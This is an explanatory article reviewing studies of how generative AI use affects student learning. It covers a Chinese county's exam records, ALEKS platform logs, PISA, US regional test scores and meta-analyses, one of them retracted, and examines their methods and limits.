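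## Exam records of 26,811 Chinese students over 30 months

None of the AI trials above followed students for much more than a semester. To study longer periods, researchers have had to use the records of students who chose whether to use AI. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) uses such records for about 90% of the secondary students in one Chinese county. It found that students who started using AI got better homework marks but much worse exam marks. The estimated losses are far larger than in any of the trials, so it matters how the researchers estimated them.

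### The county and its records

The county is in central China and has over a million people. It is fairly poor, with output per person just under $6,000 a year. Its students work towards two exams, the *zhongkao* at the end of grade 9, which sorts them into high schools, and the *gaokao* at the end of grade 12, which is the sole basis for college admission.

The local education bureau supplied the results of both exams, along with monthly exam results and weekly homework records. The monthly exams were closed-book and covered all the students' subjects, and the students' own teachers set and marked them. Students did the homework on a digital platform that logged when they opened and submitted each assignment. In late June 2025, the bureau surveyed students in grades 7 to 12, asking whether they used AI, for how many hours a week, and in which month they had started. More than 96% gave valid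 answers.

*Using AI could reduce exam scores by a fifth* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the records run from September 2022 to June 2025, which is 30 months without the summer breaks. Most students' records are shorter because the bureau supplied results only from each student's current school. Only the 8,466 students in grades 9 and 12 had three years of results, and those in grades 7 and 10 had one. The homework records cover 18,345 students and 20 months.

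Almost none of these students used AI in autumn 2022, and few did in 2023. Use rose faster from September 2024, and faster again from January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released new models. By June 2025, about 80% of the students used AI. They mostly used general chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek, which give help on demand.

### How difference-in-differences works

Strömberg and colleagues could not assign students to AI at random, so they used a method called difference-in-differences. It compares the change in one group's results with the change in a comparison group over the same period. Here is an invented example, on a scale where 100 is the average score before AI:

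| Students | Exam average in September | Exam average in April | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started using AI in October | 101 | 85 | −16 |
| Never used AI | 100 | 98 | −2 |

The estimated effect of AI is the difference between the two changes:

−16 − (−2) = −14 points.

Comparing only the April scores would give −13, which leaves out the one-point lead that the AI users had at the start. Measuring only the change in the AI users' scores would give −16, which includes the two points that students lost whether or not they used AI, perhaps because the April exam was harder.

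The method assumes that without AI, both groups' scores would have changed by the same amount, which is called the parallel trends assumption. The groups can differ from the start, but the assumption fails if the AI users would have fallen behind anyway, for example because they lost interest in school that October.

Students in the county started using AI in different months, so the researchers made a separate comparison for each starting month and averaged the results. Each comparison measured changes from the month before students started, relative to students who had still not used AI by June 2025. Before the starting month, the two groups' exam averages moved together and differed by about 0.2%.

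### Better homework and worse exams

The table shows the estimated effects once they had fully developed. Percentages are shares of the average score before AI.

| Outcome | Time since starting AI | Effect | Effect in SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homework scores | 6–10 months | +18% | +1.9 |
| Time per assignment | 6–10 months | 64 to 45 minutes | – |
| Monthly exams | 6–10 months | −20% | −1.4 |
| High school entrance exam | 2 years or more | −24% | −1.5 |
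| College entrance exam | 2 years or more | −18% | −1.3 |

An effect of −1.4 SD would put the average AI user at about the 8th percentile of students who did not use AI. The effect is this large partly because each score is an average across seven to nine subjects. Students' averages vary less than their marks in any one subject, because good and bad subjects offset each other, so the same fall in marks equals more SDs. In mathematics alone, the loss was 22%, or 0.84 SD, which corresponds to about the 20th percentile.

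The losses built up over about six months. In the Turkish trial they appeared within a single session, but the researchers had already given that chatbot the practice problems. The Chinese students had to work out for themselves how to get homework done with a general chatbot, and their homework times fell gradually as they did. AI users' monthly exam scores were down 13% on average across all the months since they started using AI.

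Homework marks also stopped being a useful guide to learning. Students with better homework marks did better in exams if they didn't use AI, but among AI users with above-average homework marks, those with higher marks did worse.

This may be why schools were slow to notice. A teacher usually sees a student's marks in only one subject, where a fall of 20% over six months is uncommon but not remarkable, occurring in about 4% of monthly records without AI. Few students had started using AI early, so by the researchers' estimate it had lowered the county's average exam score by only 3.4% over the two school years to June 2024. By June 2025 the estimate was 9.9%.

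### The entrance exams

The losses of 24% and 18% on the entrance exams apply only to students who had started using AI at least two years earlier. For all AI users, the average loss on each exam was about 7%, or about 5% under a second method that compared students with similar earlier scores. In the same month, these students' losses on ordinary school exams were 14% in grade 9 and 11% in grade 12.

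Commentators have often confused these figures. Riley (2026) wrote in *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI* that "overall student performance" fell by 24% on the high school entrance exam. But the average across all students must have fallen by less than 7%, since a fifth of them did not use AI.

The entrance exams are a stronger test of learning than the monthly ones. They cover several years of material, and outside experts set and mark them. A mathematics question may combine algebra and geometry without indicating which method to use. Students also have a strong reason to try hard, so low scores are unlikely to reflect a lack of effort.

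However, the estimates are less secure. A student takes each entrance exam only once, so the researchers had to use an ordinary school exam as the "before" score, and they could not check whether the two groups' scores had been moving in parallel. They did find that the scores of grade 12 students who later used AI had differed from the others' by only 0.1 points on the June 2022 high school entrance exam.

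### Hours of use, subjects and earlier marks

Students who reported more AI use had larger losses:

| Students | Change in monthly exam scores after 6–10 months |
|---|---|
| Use AI up to 1 hour a week | −5% |
| Use AI 5 hours a week or more | −30% |
| Grades 7 to 9 | −24% |
| Grades 10 to 12 | −17% |
| Top third before AI | −24% |
| Bottom third before AI | −16% |
| Boys | −22% |
| Girls | −18% |

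The first two rows are what we would expect if AI caused the losses. But students reported their hours of AI use only once, at the end, and students who fall behind may use AI more as a result. Longer hours of use also explain most of the difference between boys and girls.

Stronger students lost more, which fits the research on how much help is best, since a full solution takes away practice that they are ready for. The larger loss may also partly reflect the scale, because both groups' losses are percentages of the same overall average and students with high marks have more to lose.

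Differences in AI use between subjects don't readily explain the differences in losses. Losses averaged 27% in the social sciences, about 22% in mathematics and the natural sciences, 17% in English and 9% in Chinese. Within the social sciences, politics and geography had the largest losses. But students reported using AI most for mathematics (66%) and English (55%), and only 30% to 40% used it for any other subject. If the loss in each subject depended on AI use in that subject, geography should have had a smaller loss than mathematics. Perhaps homework matters more in subjects with many facts to memorise, or perhaps students who outsource some of their homework study less in general. A student who lost interest in school for reasons unrelated to AI might show a similar pattern.

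Strömberg and colleagues point out that the order of the subjects was nearly the same on the monthly and entrance exams, and argue that another cause would be unlikely to produce the same pattern. This is a good argument against quirks of one exam being the cause, but a general loss of interest would probably affect both exams.

### Students who kept up their homework time

The platform did not record whether students copied answers from AI, so the researchers inferred it from the time spent on each assignment. Students without AI generally took at least 50 minutes. The researchers therefore classified AI users who took less than 50 minutes as outsourcing, and those who took less than 45 as outsourcing fully. By these definitions, 81% of students who had used AI for more than five months were outsourcing, and 50% were doing so fully. They had high homework marks and very low exam marks, which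 is what copying would produce.

In his essay *the 50 percent problem*, Benjamin Riley, who writes about AI and education, at first took the second figure to mean half of all students. He later corrected this to half of AI users after five months. With 80% of students using AI, that would be 40% of all students if every user had reached five months of use, but many had only just started.

The remaining AI users took 50 to 65 minutes. They scored about the same on exams as students without AI who took the same time, but got higher homework marks, so they were probably using AI for at least some of the work. Their exam scores had been about average before they started using AI.

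People have drawn opposite conclusions from this group. Blake Richards, a researcher at Google, argued that AI users do as well as others or better after accounting for study time. *The Economist*, as quoted in Slashdot's *AI Boosted Homework Scores, Then Exam Scores Dropped* (2026), concluded that AI helps students who use it "intelligently". Sheremeta wrote in *Economics of Everyday Life #3* (2026): "The tool was not the variable. The effort was." Riley replied that accounting for study time removes the main finding, because AI led most students to study less.

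Riley is right about the overall effect. If AI causes a student to spend 45 minutes on an assignment instead of 64, the learning she loses by working 19 fewer minutes is part of AI's effect. Richards's comparison tests the narrower question of whether AI also makes the remaining minutes less useful. The results suggest that it does not for students who keep working, as predicted by the distinction between study time and learning per minute.

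Even these students may have lost a little. Without AI, students spent an average of 64 minutes on homework, and those who took longer did better in exams. A student who goes from 64 minutes to 55 and then scores like other 55-minute students does slightly worse than before. Homework sessions of more than 65 minutes also almost disappeared. Strömberg told Riley by email that only four students took that long after five months of AI use, though the paper says none did.

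Requiring every student to spend an hour on homework might not prevent the losses, because the students in the study chose how long to work. Those who worked longer may have had stricter parents or a better idea of how to study with AI, even though their earlier marks were similar to those of the other students. The researchers make the same point and suggest that longer homework might need to come with advice on how to use AI for learning.

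### Were the students about to fall behind anyway?

AI users and non-users appeared similar before the users started using AI. Their earlier exam scores were close, and the largest difference in background was that 16% of AI users had parents in knowledge-intensive jobs, compared with 12.5% of non-users. Some of the background data look unreliable. The records list about half of the families as earning less than 500 yuan (roughly $70) a month, in a county where output per person is nearly $500 a month. The similarity in exam scores is therefore better evidence that the groups were comparable than the similarity in income.

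The greater danger is that something else affects a student's marks just as she starts using AI. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes gives the example of parents who leave to work in another part of China. Their child's marks may drop, and she may also turn to a chatbot because nobody at home can help her. Difference-in-differences would then count the effect of the parents' absence as an effect of AI.

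Strömberg and colleagues answer that such events would also affect students not using AI, whose scores almost never fell this far. They count only five students whose average fell by more than 20% over six months without AI. The count includes the period when hardly anyone used AI, so it is not low simply because every struggling student had already started using AI. Demombynes accepts that such events could not explain the whole result, but thinks the true effect could be somewhat smaller.

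This answer convinces me that shocks don't explain most of the loss, but I am less convinced that they explain none of it. A student who gets her first smartphone may install a chatbot in the same week as several games, and the games could account for a few points of the fall. The researchers' figures on large falls are also inconsistent. According to a note to one graph, only 4 of 212,370 monthly records show a fall of 12% or more, which cannot be right if five students fell by over 20% on the same measure. Both numbers are surprisingly low for thousands of teenagers, some of whom must have been seriously ill or had trouble at home.

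To check whether the loss came from teachers changing their own exams as more students used AI, the researchers looked at county-wide exams, where all schools use the same questions. The loss there was about 23%. They also checked whether AI users had distracted their classmates, which would lower the comparison group's scores, and found no clear link between non-users' scores and the share of AI users in their class. The estimated loss for months 6 to 10 was between 19.8% and 20.1% across different statistical models.

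### Start dates before ChatGPT

The study depends on students correctly reporting when they started using AI, in some cases more than two years earlier. Teachers told them to look up the registration dates in their apps, but the researchers could not see whether they did. They argue that errors would show up in the scores. If students had reported starting later than they really did, their scores would already have been falling before the reported date, and they were not. If students had reported starting too early, the losses would seem to develop slowly, which might partly explain why they took six months to build up.

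This does not explain the earliest cases. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and students in mainland China could reach it only by getting around a ban. Doubao did not appear until August 2023. Yet the researchers estimate a loss of about 25% in early 2023 among students who had supposedly used AI for five months, and so had started in autumn 2022. The researchers also follow a separate group who reported starting in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

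It is unclear which tools these students used. The researchers say only that the AI systems widely available at the time were more limited. As evidence that Chinese tools were good enough, they cite a test in which two models answered about 90% of school questions correctly, but both models came out in late 2023. Some students may have been thinking of older homework apps, which find a stored solution to a photographed question. Those students could still have outsourced their homework without using a chatbot.

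Faulty memory alone does not explain these results either. If a student started using a chatbot in late 2023 but reported October 2022, her scores should not have fallen until late 2023, but this group's losses were already large in early 2023. Probably either something other than a chatbot lowered these students' scores, or their reported dates and scores are linked in a way that the researchers have not identified. The exam records also provide little baseline for this group, because they begin in September 2022, only one month before the reported start.

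Few students reported starting this early, so they probably have little influence on the 20% loss in monthly exams. Doubtful start dates matter more for the entrance exam results. A student who had used AI for two years by June 2025 must have started by June 2023, before Doubao was available. The losses of 24% and 18% therefore depend entirely on students whose reported start dates are the hardest to believe. I would put more weight on the average losses of 5% to 7%, which include the many students who started later. Repeating the analysis without students who reported starting before autumn 2023 would show how much the monthly results depend on the early group.

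### Whether the loss is too large

Demombynes calls 1.4 SD "extraordinarily large" for education research, and compares it with the gain of about 0.3 SD from the Nigerian after-school programme. The figure might be an underestimate, because AI users' low scores inflate the SD of 14.7 points. Among students in grades 9 and 12 who never used AI, the SD in September 2022 was 9.8 points. Using that SD, a fall of 20 points is about 2 SD.

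Strömberg and colleagues reply that their result is similar to the Turkish one, where an open chatbot lowered exam scores by 17%. But percentages of the average score are a poor way to compare losses on different exams. Average scores in the Turkish study were low, so the 17% loss was only about 0.2 SD. The Chinese loss in mathematics is about four times as large in SD. Months of outsourcing could do much more damage than one session, but the similar percentages are not evidence of that.

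The lost study time also looks too small to explain the result. Students in the county spend about 43 hours a week on learning, 35 of them in class and about 8 on their main homework. AI saved them about 2.5 hours:

2.5 / 43 ≈ 6%.

If exam scores were proportional to hours of study, they would have fallen by 6%, not 20%. But a student who outsources an assignment also learns little in the time she still spends on it. In the extreme case, in which AI users learn nothing at all from homework, they lose

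8 / 43 ≈ 19%

of their learning time. This is close to the estimated loss, but it would require nearly every AI user to get nothing from homework, and a fifth of the long-term users seem to have lost very little.

The researchers offer several possible explanations for the mismatch. Homework involves retrieval practice, which may teach more per hour than listening in class. Students who outsource their main homework probably also outsource smaller tasks that the platform does not record. Students who have not practised last week's material may also follow this week's lesson less well, a compounding effect that earlier research suggested but had hardly tested. These explanations are plausible, but the study measures none of them. The mismatch is therefore another reason to suspect that the true loss is smaller, though it does not disprove the result.

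Riley asked three unnamed education researchers to review the methods, and all three were favourable. The design is much better than a simple comparison of users and non-users. The checks make it likely that AI use harmed these students' exam results, but the early start dates and the lost study time leave the size of the harm uncertain. Straight Arrow's *Is AI helping students learn* cautioned that this is only one study from one country. Chinese students do a lot of homework and face unusually important exams, so students elsewhere might lose more or less.

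### A shrinking loss

Students who had used AI for five months were about 25% behind in early 2023 and about 16% behind in June 2025. The gap could have narrowed because the mix of students using AI changed, so the researchers also followed the October 2022 group over time. That group's losses shrank in much the same way. The researchers suggest that students or teachers were adapting to AI.

That may be true, but the October 2022 group also grew older. These students were in grades 7 and 10 when the records began and grades 9 and 12 when they ended, because only those grades had three years of records. Students spend much of their final year preparing for the entrance exams, and teachers told the researchers that high school students had more supervised work and stricter limits on AI. Supervision could have reduced the losses even if nobody learned to use AI better. The starting figure of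 25% also comes from the doubtful reports of autumn 2022, so the true decline may be smaller or may not have happened.

The records end in June 2025, so they do not cover students using the much stronger models and AI agents of 2026. Better chatbots could make the losses smaller or larger, since they are better both at explaining material and at doing students' homework for them.

### Lost skills or skills never learned

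Students took the exams without AI, and the pattern of losses suggests that scores fell more because students failed to learn new material than because they forgot old material. Monthly exams cover recent lessons, and scores on them fell within six months. Entrance exams cover several years, and the losses there grew only as students spent more of those years using AI. A student who started using AI in January 2025 had studied most of the material without it. If AI had damaged skills she already had, her entrance exam score should have dropped quickly too. This conclusion is tentative because the slow growth of the entrance exam losses depends on the early start dates.

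The study cannot show whether the losses are permanent, because it has no group that stopped using AI. It counts students as AI users from the month they started, even if they later stopped. Students who went back to doing their own homework might catch up within a term, or they might struggle because they had missed the basics. AI companies in China disable their products during the main entrance exams, according to Riley, but that break is too short to answer the question. Researchers would need to follow students who gave up AI for several months and compare their later exam results with those of students who kept using it.

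## Student surveys, study logs and other test records

The Chinese exam records cover only one county. Evidence from other countries comes from student surveys, logs from a mathematics platform, and test results. Some of these sources cover millions of students, but nobody assigned those students to use AI or not, so researchers need another way to separate the effect of AI from differences between the students who use it and those who don't.

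### What students report about their thinking

For *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues surveyed 299 science, engineering and mathematics students at five North American universities between April and June 2025. Students rated how much they trusted AI and how routinely they used it in coursework. They also answered questions about three habits: reflection (checking their own understanding), critical thinking (questioning evidence and considering alternatives) and need for understanding (wanting to know why something works).

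Students who trusted AI more used it more, and those who used it more reported less of all three habits. The table shows the predicted difference between two students whose AI use differs by one SD:

| Habit | Difference for the heavier user |
|---|---|
| Reflection | −0.66 SD |
| Critical thinking | −0.41 SD |
| Need for understanding | −0.21 SD |

The first difference is large, but students reported both their AI use and their habits in a single questionnaire that took seven to ten minutes. They took no test of how well they think, so the results show only how they describe their thinking. Students in the Turkish trial misjudged their own learning, and these students may misjudge their habits too. A student who disapproves of AI might also understate her use of it and overstate how much she reflects.

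In the questionnaire that accompanies PISA, by contrast, 15-year-olds who use AI for schoolwork almost every day tend to report more curiosity than those who use it only occasionally, according to the OECD. Those who often use it "to help me learn" are also more likely to say that they seek help when they need it. It is more likely that different kinds of students become heavy users in the two settings than that AI makes university students less interested in understanding and teenagers more curious.

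### Which came first

If a survey found that heavy AI users reflect less, the answers wouldn't show why, because students in very different situations would give the same ones. One student may ask a chatbot whenever she is stuck and gradually stop noticing what she doesn't understand. Another may use AI to get through a required statistics course she never cared about. A third may have a night job that leaves her no time to reflect or do her own homework.

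Choudhuri and colleagues used a statistical model in which trust leads to AI use and AI use leads to weaker habits. They chose the direction of these links before analysing the data, and a correlation is equally strong in either direction. They write about the "effects" of AI throughout but acknowledge in their limitations that the survey shows associations, not causes.

Surveying the same students twice would help. Among students who reflected equally in September, researchers could check whether the heavier AI users reflected less by May. This would rule out differences that already existed in September as the explanation, but not later changes, such as a night job that started in October.

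Newspapers often overlook the difference between how students use AI and how it affects their learning. In *70% of teens admit to using AI for schoolwork*, O'Neill (2026) wrote that AI was causing test scores to plunge, and attributed this claim to a survey by Common Sense Media, an American organisation that studies children's use of media. The survey figures in her article describe only how teenagers use AI, such as the 35% who used it to fix or improve an answer. She also quotes a 15-year-old who got mostly B's in algebra while an AI tool did his daily work, then failed his final exam. His story illustrates the difference between performance and learning well, but one student's results cannot show what happens to most students.

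### Why admitted cheating barely changed

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) cites two surveys of middle and high school students in which admitted cheating was already high before ChatGPT and stayed about the same afterwards. We might expect an increase if AI has changed how students work.

Students may be embarrassed to admit cheating, or may disagree about what counts. One who has AI rewrite a paragraph may think it is like using a spellchecker. Some may also have switched methods. A student who used to copy from a friend and now copies from a chatbot would answer "yes" in both years. If the survey asks only whether she cheated, it will not record an increase from once a term to every night.

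Surveys designed to make it easier for students to admit cheating have found that 20% to 34% of university students used AI to cheat, but they do not show how often. In an earlier study, Rismanchian and others examined the work and behaviour of 70 undergraduates instead of relying on what they said. A fifth of them relied heavily on AI for every written assignment in a philosophy course. More than half of the students whose work showed clear signs of AI use denied using it.

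### Word problems and graphs

Study logs avoid this difficulty because they record what students did. Rismanchian and colleagues analysed 3.2 million records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform that more than four million students use each year. The records run from 2015 to 2025 and cover courses from grade 5 to college algebra.

ALEKS does not record whether a student has a chatbot open in another window, so the researchers compared word problems with interactive graph problems. A student can paste a word problem, such as the one about two taps filling a tank, into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. In a graph problem, she has to read a plot and work with a graphing tool on the page. She has no text to paste, and she would still have to draw the graph herself if a chatbot gave her a written answer.

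This difference-in-differences analysis compares types of problem instead of groups of students. If students became weaker at mathematics in general after the pandemic, or ALEKS changed its lessons, time spent on both types should change. If students were pasting problems into chatbots, only time spent on word problems should fall.

The time students spent on graph problems stayed about the same. The table shows how far the time on word problems had fallen relative to graph problems by 2025, eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release:

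| Students | Change in relative study time | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 5 | −1.3% | −8.8% to +6.7% |
| Middle school | −9.0% | −14.9% to −2.9% |
| High school | −31.3% | −37.3% to −25.4% |
| College | −26.9% | −34.2% to −19.0% |

The age pattern makes sense because ten-year-olds do less unsupervised work online than college students. An earlier trend does not explain the fall, because older students had been getting slightly slower at word problems relative to graph problems before ChatGPT.

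The researchers assumed a steady trend, and these percentages are its end points. In college, relative time fell by an estimated 2.8% each quarter, which compounds to about 27% over eleven quarters. When they instead assumed a single drop at ChatGPT's release, they estimated falls of 10% in college and 14% in high school. Those figures are closer to an average over the whole period, including the early months when few students used AI.

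A fall of 27% does not mean that every student works 27% faster. The researchers believe that some students who spend only seconds on a problem pull the average down, according to FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI*. Suppose that a normal attempt takes four minutes and a pasted one takes 20 seconds, or a twelfth as long. The researchers averaged the logarithms of the times, which gives very short attempts a lot of influence. If students pasted one problem in eight, the average would be multiplied by

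(1/12)^(1/8) ≈ 0.73,

which is the whole fall. The logs are therefore compatible with students still doing most word problems themselves.

### The same problems under supervision

More than 400 American colleges use an ALEKS test to decide which mathematics course a new student should take. Some students take it at a supervised test centre and others alone at home. After ChatGPT's release, the relative time students spent on word problems fell by 11.6% in the unsupervised tests but did not change in the supervised ones, where the confidence interval was narrow (−3.0% to +3.1%).

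Students became quicker at word problems only when unsupervised, which is strong evidence that many use AI then. If they had become quicker at solving the problems themselves, perhaps because AI had taught them well, they would also have been quicker under supervision.

To find out whether the students also learned less, the researchers looked at retakes. A student typically takes the placement test once without supervision, practises on the platform, and then takes it again for the result that counts. ALEKS chooses most questions based on the student's earlier answers, which would distort a comparison over time, so the researchers used only the one question in 30 that it assigns at random. This left 6,698 answers from supervised tests between mid-2020 and the end of 2025.

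On these questions, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. If students used to get 80% of word problems right, the odds were 80/20 = 4. After a 25% fall they are

4 × 0.75 = 3,

or three right answers for every wrong one, which is 75%. The loss in this example is therefore five percentage points. The confidence interval for the multiplier runs from 0.56 to 0.98, so the new figure could be anywhere from 69% to just under 80%.

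FutureEd reports a much larger drop, from about 80% correct to about 60%, and describes it as a fall of roughly 25% in the odds. That is a 25% fall in the percentage, but the odds fall from 4 to 1.5, or by more than 60%, so the 25% estimate does not support a loss of 20 percentage points. The raw yearly averages may have dropped further than the researchers' estimate, which accounts for differences between questions and compares word problems with graph problems.

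In unsupervised tests, the odds of a correct answer rose by 85%, which would take students from 80% to 88%.

### How far the ALEKS results show lost learning

The result for learning is much less certain than the result for study time. The researchers randomly relabelled questions as word or graph problems 1,000 times to see how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the real one. It did so 5.6% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, but 2.7% of the time when they swapped labels only between questions of similar difficulty.

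Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI can explain why supervised scores fell while unsupervised scores rose. The rise is hard to explain any other way, but the fall could have a separate cause. Word problems require more reading than graph problems, and teenagers' reading has been getting worse in many countries. Weaker reading could lower supervised scores on word problems while AI raises unsupervised ones. The earlier results in this comparison also all come from 2020 to 2022, when the pandemic had disrupted schooling. Neither point explains why students spend less time on word problems only when unsupervised, but either could account for some of the five-point fall in supervised scores.

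The study times and the retakes also come from different groups of students, so the researchers cannot show that the students who rushed through their practice were the ones who later did badly. Each year's students are new, so the results are better explained by students never learning to solve word problems than by students losing the ability.

Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, the company that owns ALEKS, and the fifth has interned there. The company might prefer not to publicise that students skip its exercises, but it could benefit if colleges buy more supervised testing. Rismanchian and colleagues offer anonymised data on request, so other researchers could check the analysis.

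The method will also work less well in future. Current chatbots can read a screenshot of a graph, and AI agents can operate a web page, so students can increasingly hand over graph problems too. If they do, the difference between the two types of problem will shrink, and a repeat of the study with data from 2026 could find a smaller effect even if students are learning less from both.

### PISA scores of users and non-users

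PISA 2025 was the first round since chatbots became common, and it asked students how often they used AI for particular schoolwork tasks. Students who never used it to summarise texts, research new topics or draft assignments generally scored higher in science than those who did. After adjusting for family background, the OECD found that students who used AI weekly "to help me learn" scored about as well as those who never did, while those who used it daily or only occasionally (twice a month or less) scored lower.

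The low scores of light users suggest that AI is not the main explanation. Students who asked a chatbot to summarise a text once or twice a year scored lower than those who did so between once a month and twice a week. Such rare use can hardly have harmed their science learning much, so something else about them must explain at least part of the difference.

Non-users tend to come from poorer homes, which usually goes with lower scores, so family income does not explain why they did well. Perhaps many of them do not need help with their schoolwork. The OECD says the results may reflect "a complex mix of who adopts AI and how they use it". Hong (2026), in *Students are using AI in school and test scores are down*, quotes this warning but also writes that PISA found AI "has led to a decline in multiple student skills", a causal claim that PISA cannot support.

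Weekly and daily AI users scored slightly higher than other students if their lessons had included judging the quality of AI-generated information. However, advantaged students get more of these lessons, and after adjusting for the backgrounds of students and schools, the OECD found no overall link between the lessons and science scores.

The changes since the 2022 round are also hard to attribute to AI. The OECD (2026) reports that average scores in reading and mathematics fell to the lowest PISA has recorded, but science scores were stable after falling for more than a decade. If AI had sharply reduced what students learn in every subject, science scores should have fallen too. The OECD also reports that the share of "hasty readers", who read quickly but inaccurately, nearly doubled to 9% between 2018 and 2025. More than half of that period was before ChatGPT's release.

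One change, a drop in homework time, resembles the ALEKS results. Students reported spending about 1.4 hours a day on homework, 11% less than in 2022. They may be working faster with AI, or teachers may be setting less homework.

MobileSyrup's *AI chatbots hurt Canadian teens' education, says McGill prof* (2026) reported in October on a study that attributes teenagers' lower test scores to greater reliance on AI. The question of cause arises again here, since teenagers who were already struggling may have turned to AI for help. The strength of the claim depends on whether the researchers knew how the same teenagers had scored before they relied on AI. KPMG Canada (2026) found that 75% of students use generative AI in their schoolwork, though only 12% of the students in its survey were in high school.

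### American test scores by region

*Little Impact of ChatGPT Availability on High School Student Test Score Performance* (2026) compares regions rather than individual users and non-users. In 2023 and 2024, Americans used ChatGPT much less in the summer, when schools were closed. The author took a large summer drop in a region as a sign that students there used ChatGPT heavily for schoolwork, then used results from 75 tests to check whether high school scores in those regions were lower than usual.

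Most estimates of the link between a region's ChatGPT use and its students' test scores were close to zero, and the few significant ones were small. This held for different subjects and for both high and low scorers. There was also no link among children in grades 3 to 5, who were mostly too young to use ChatGPT for schoolwork. This makes it less likely that a faster recovery from the pandemic in regions with heavy use hid some harm from AI.

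However, regional averages can easily hide a moderate loss. Suppose that 50% of students in one region use AI heavily and 40% in another, and that each heavy user loses 0.3 SD. The regions' averages would then differ by only

(0.50 − 0.40) × 0.3 = 0.03 SD.

The summer drop is also a rough measure of students' use because it reflects schoolwork's share of all ChatGPT use. A region where many adults use ChatGPT at work may have a small drop even if its students use it heavily. In 2025, the drop disappeared because people were using ChatGPT for so many other purposes. The method therefore cannot cover the period when students have used AI most.

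The study is better evidence against a very large effect. If heavy users lost 1.4 SD, as long-term users in the Chinese county did, the two regions in the example would differ by 0.14 SD, which would be much easier to detect. American students may have used AI less, or less often to do their homework for them, but the results make it unlikely that losses of that size were widespread in American high schools by 2024.

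### University grades

University records cover whole degrees, but grades often include work that students did with AI. *Little Impact of ChatGPT Availability on High School Student Test Score Performance* summarises a study at a large Israeli university that compared courses in which AI could help a lot with courses in which it could not. After ChatGPT's release, grades in the courses where AI could help a lot rose by about 1 point out of 100, and by 2.5 points among weaker students. Students who had done better in those courses did no better in later courses where AI was less useful. The higher grades therefore seem to reflect better performance rather than more learning.

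*Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) tested whether grades still distinguish stronger students from weaker ones. If AI let anyone produce good coursework, students' college admission test scores should have become worse at predicting their grades. The researchers found no detectable change of this kind in the courses most open to AI, compared with other courses. But this method would miss a drop in learning that was the same for every student, because their ranking would not change.

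## Reviews that pool many studies

The studies so far have found gains, losses and no difference, and many were too small to show much on their own. A meta-analysis combines such results into one average. Researchers search for every study that meets their criteria, convert each result to standard deviations, and give more weight to more precise results, which usually come from larger studies. They also estimate heterogeneity, which is how much the results vary beyond what chance would produce.

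The calculator reviews used this method and kept tests with and without calculators apart. Several reviews of AI have mixed the two kinds of test. Here is an invented review of two equally precise studies:

| Study | Final test | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| A | Essay written with the chatbot open | +0.9 SD |
| B | Closed-book exam | −0.1 SD |

The average is (0.9 − 0.1) / 2 = +0.4 SD. A headline might read "AI raises learning by 0.4 SD," although the only study that tested students working alone found a small loss. More studies would not fix this. With fifty studies of each kind and similar results, the average would still be about 0.4 SD, but its confidence interval would be much narrower, so readers would trust it more.

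### A retracted review of 51 studies

In May 2025, Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University published a meta-analysis of 51 studies in *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications*, a Nature Portfolio journal. They reported that ChatGPT improved learning performance by 0.867 SD, enough to move an average student to about the 81st percentile, and recommended using it broadly at various grade levels. People opened the paper almost 400,000 times within a month, according to 404 Media's *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education* (2026). Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026) reports that other researchers cited it over 500 times.

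The size of the effect was itself a reason for doubt. Contractor and Reyes cite a review of 747 randomised trials in education in which the median effect on standardised tests was 0.10 SD. An effect of 0.867 would be unusually large even on a test written for one study.

In *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025) About ChatGPT*, Ingebrigtsen and Lukic found many errors in the numbers that Wang and Fan took from the original studies, as well as inconsistent reporting and problems with the analysis. When two weeks of correspondence with Wang and Fan did not resolve these problems, Ingebrigtsen and Lukic urged the journal's editors to consider retraction.

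Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026), in *Color Me Confounded*, examined the studies Wang and Fan had pooled and found more basic mistakes. Wang and Fan had counted one study twice, and had included a paper with no control group and another that was itself a meta-analysis. A fourth paper had been retracted by the time Lawson and colleagues checked.

The journal retracted the meta-analysis on 22 April 2026. The editor cited discrepancies that undermined confidence in the analysis and conclusions, and said Wang and Fan had not responded to correspondence about the retraction. The retraction removes a claim that AI helps students but is not evidence that it harms them. Most of the underlying studies remain in circulation, and 31 of the 51 articles appear in another influential review.

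### Sixty-nine studies and an effect of 0.7

*Does ChatGPT enhance student learning?* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examined 69 studies published between 2022 and 2024, pooled 62 of them, and reported that ChatGPT raised academic performance by 0.70 standard deviations. Yan and colleagues objected that the review was meant to study learning but measured performance, so the effect probably reflects immediate success on tasks. They pointed to an experiment in which undergraduates gave better feedback on classmates' work with AI help, but the improvement shrank once researchers removed the AI.

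In their check, Lawson and colleagues found 48 comparisons that measured learning directly, for example with a test or a marked essay. This objection applies to seven of them, in which the ChatGPT group could use ChatGPT during the final test. In a translation study, for instance, one group translated the test passage with ChatGPT and the other did it by hand.

These seven comparisons probably do not explain most of the 0.70. Suppose that all 48 counted equally and averaged 0.70, and that the seven averaged 1.5. The other 41 would then average

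(48 × 0.70 − 7 × 1.5) / 41 ≈ 0.56 SD.

Lawson and colleagues may not have identified every assisted test, because many of the studies described their methods poorly. Unfair comparisons look like a bigger problem. Lawson and colleagues checked whether both groups had similar teaching methods, the same practice for the test and the same study time. Only 6 of 63 comparisons clearly met all three conditions, 20 clearly broke at least one, and there was too little information to judge the other 37. Where the teaching methods differed, the difference favoured the ChatGPT group in 18 of 19 cases, for example because only that group received feedback.

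In 27 comparisons, the ChatGPT group did significantly better on a test taken without ChatGPT, but only one of these clearly met all three conditions. The six that met them overall include the German sunscreen experiment, in which students using Google did better than students using ChatGPT.

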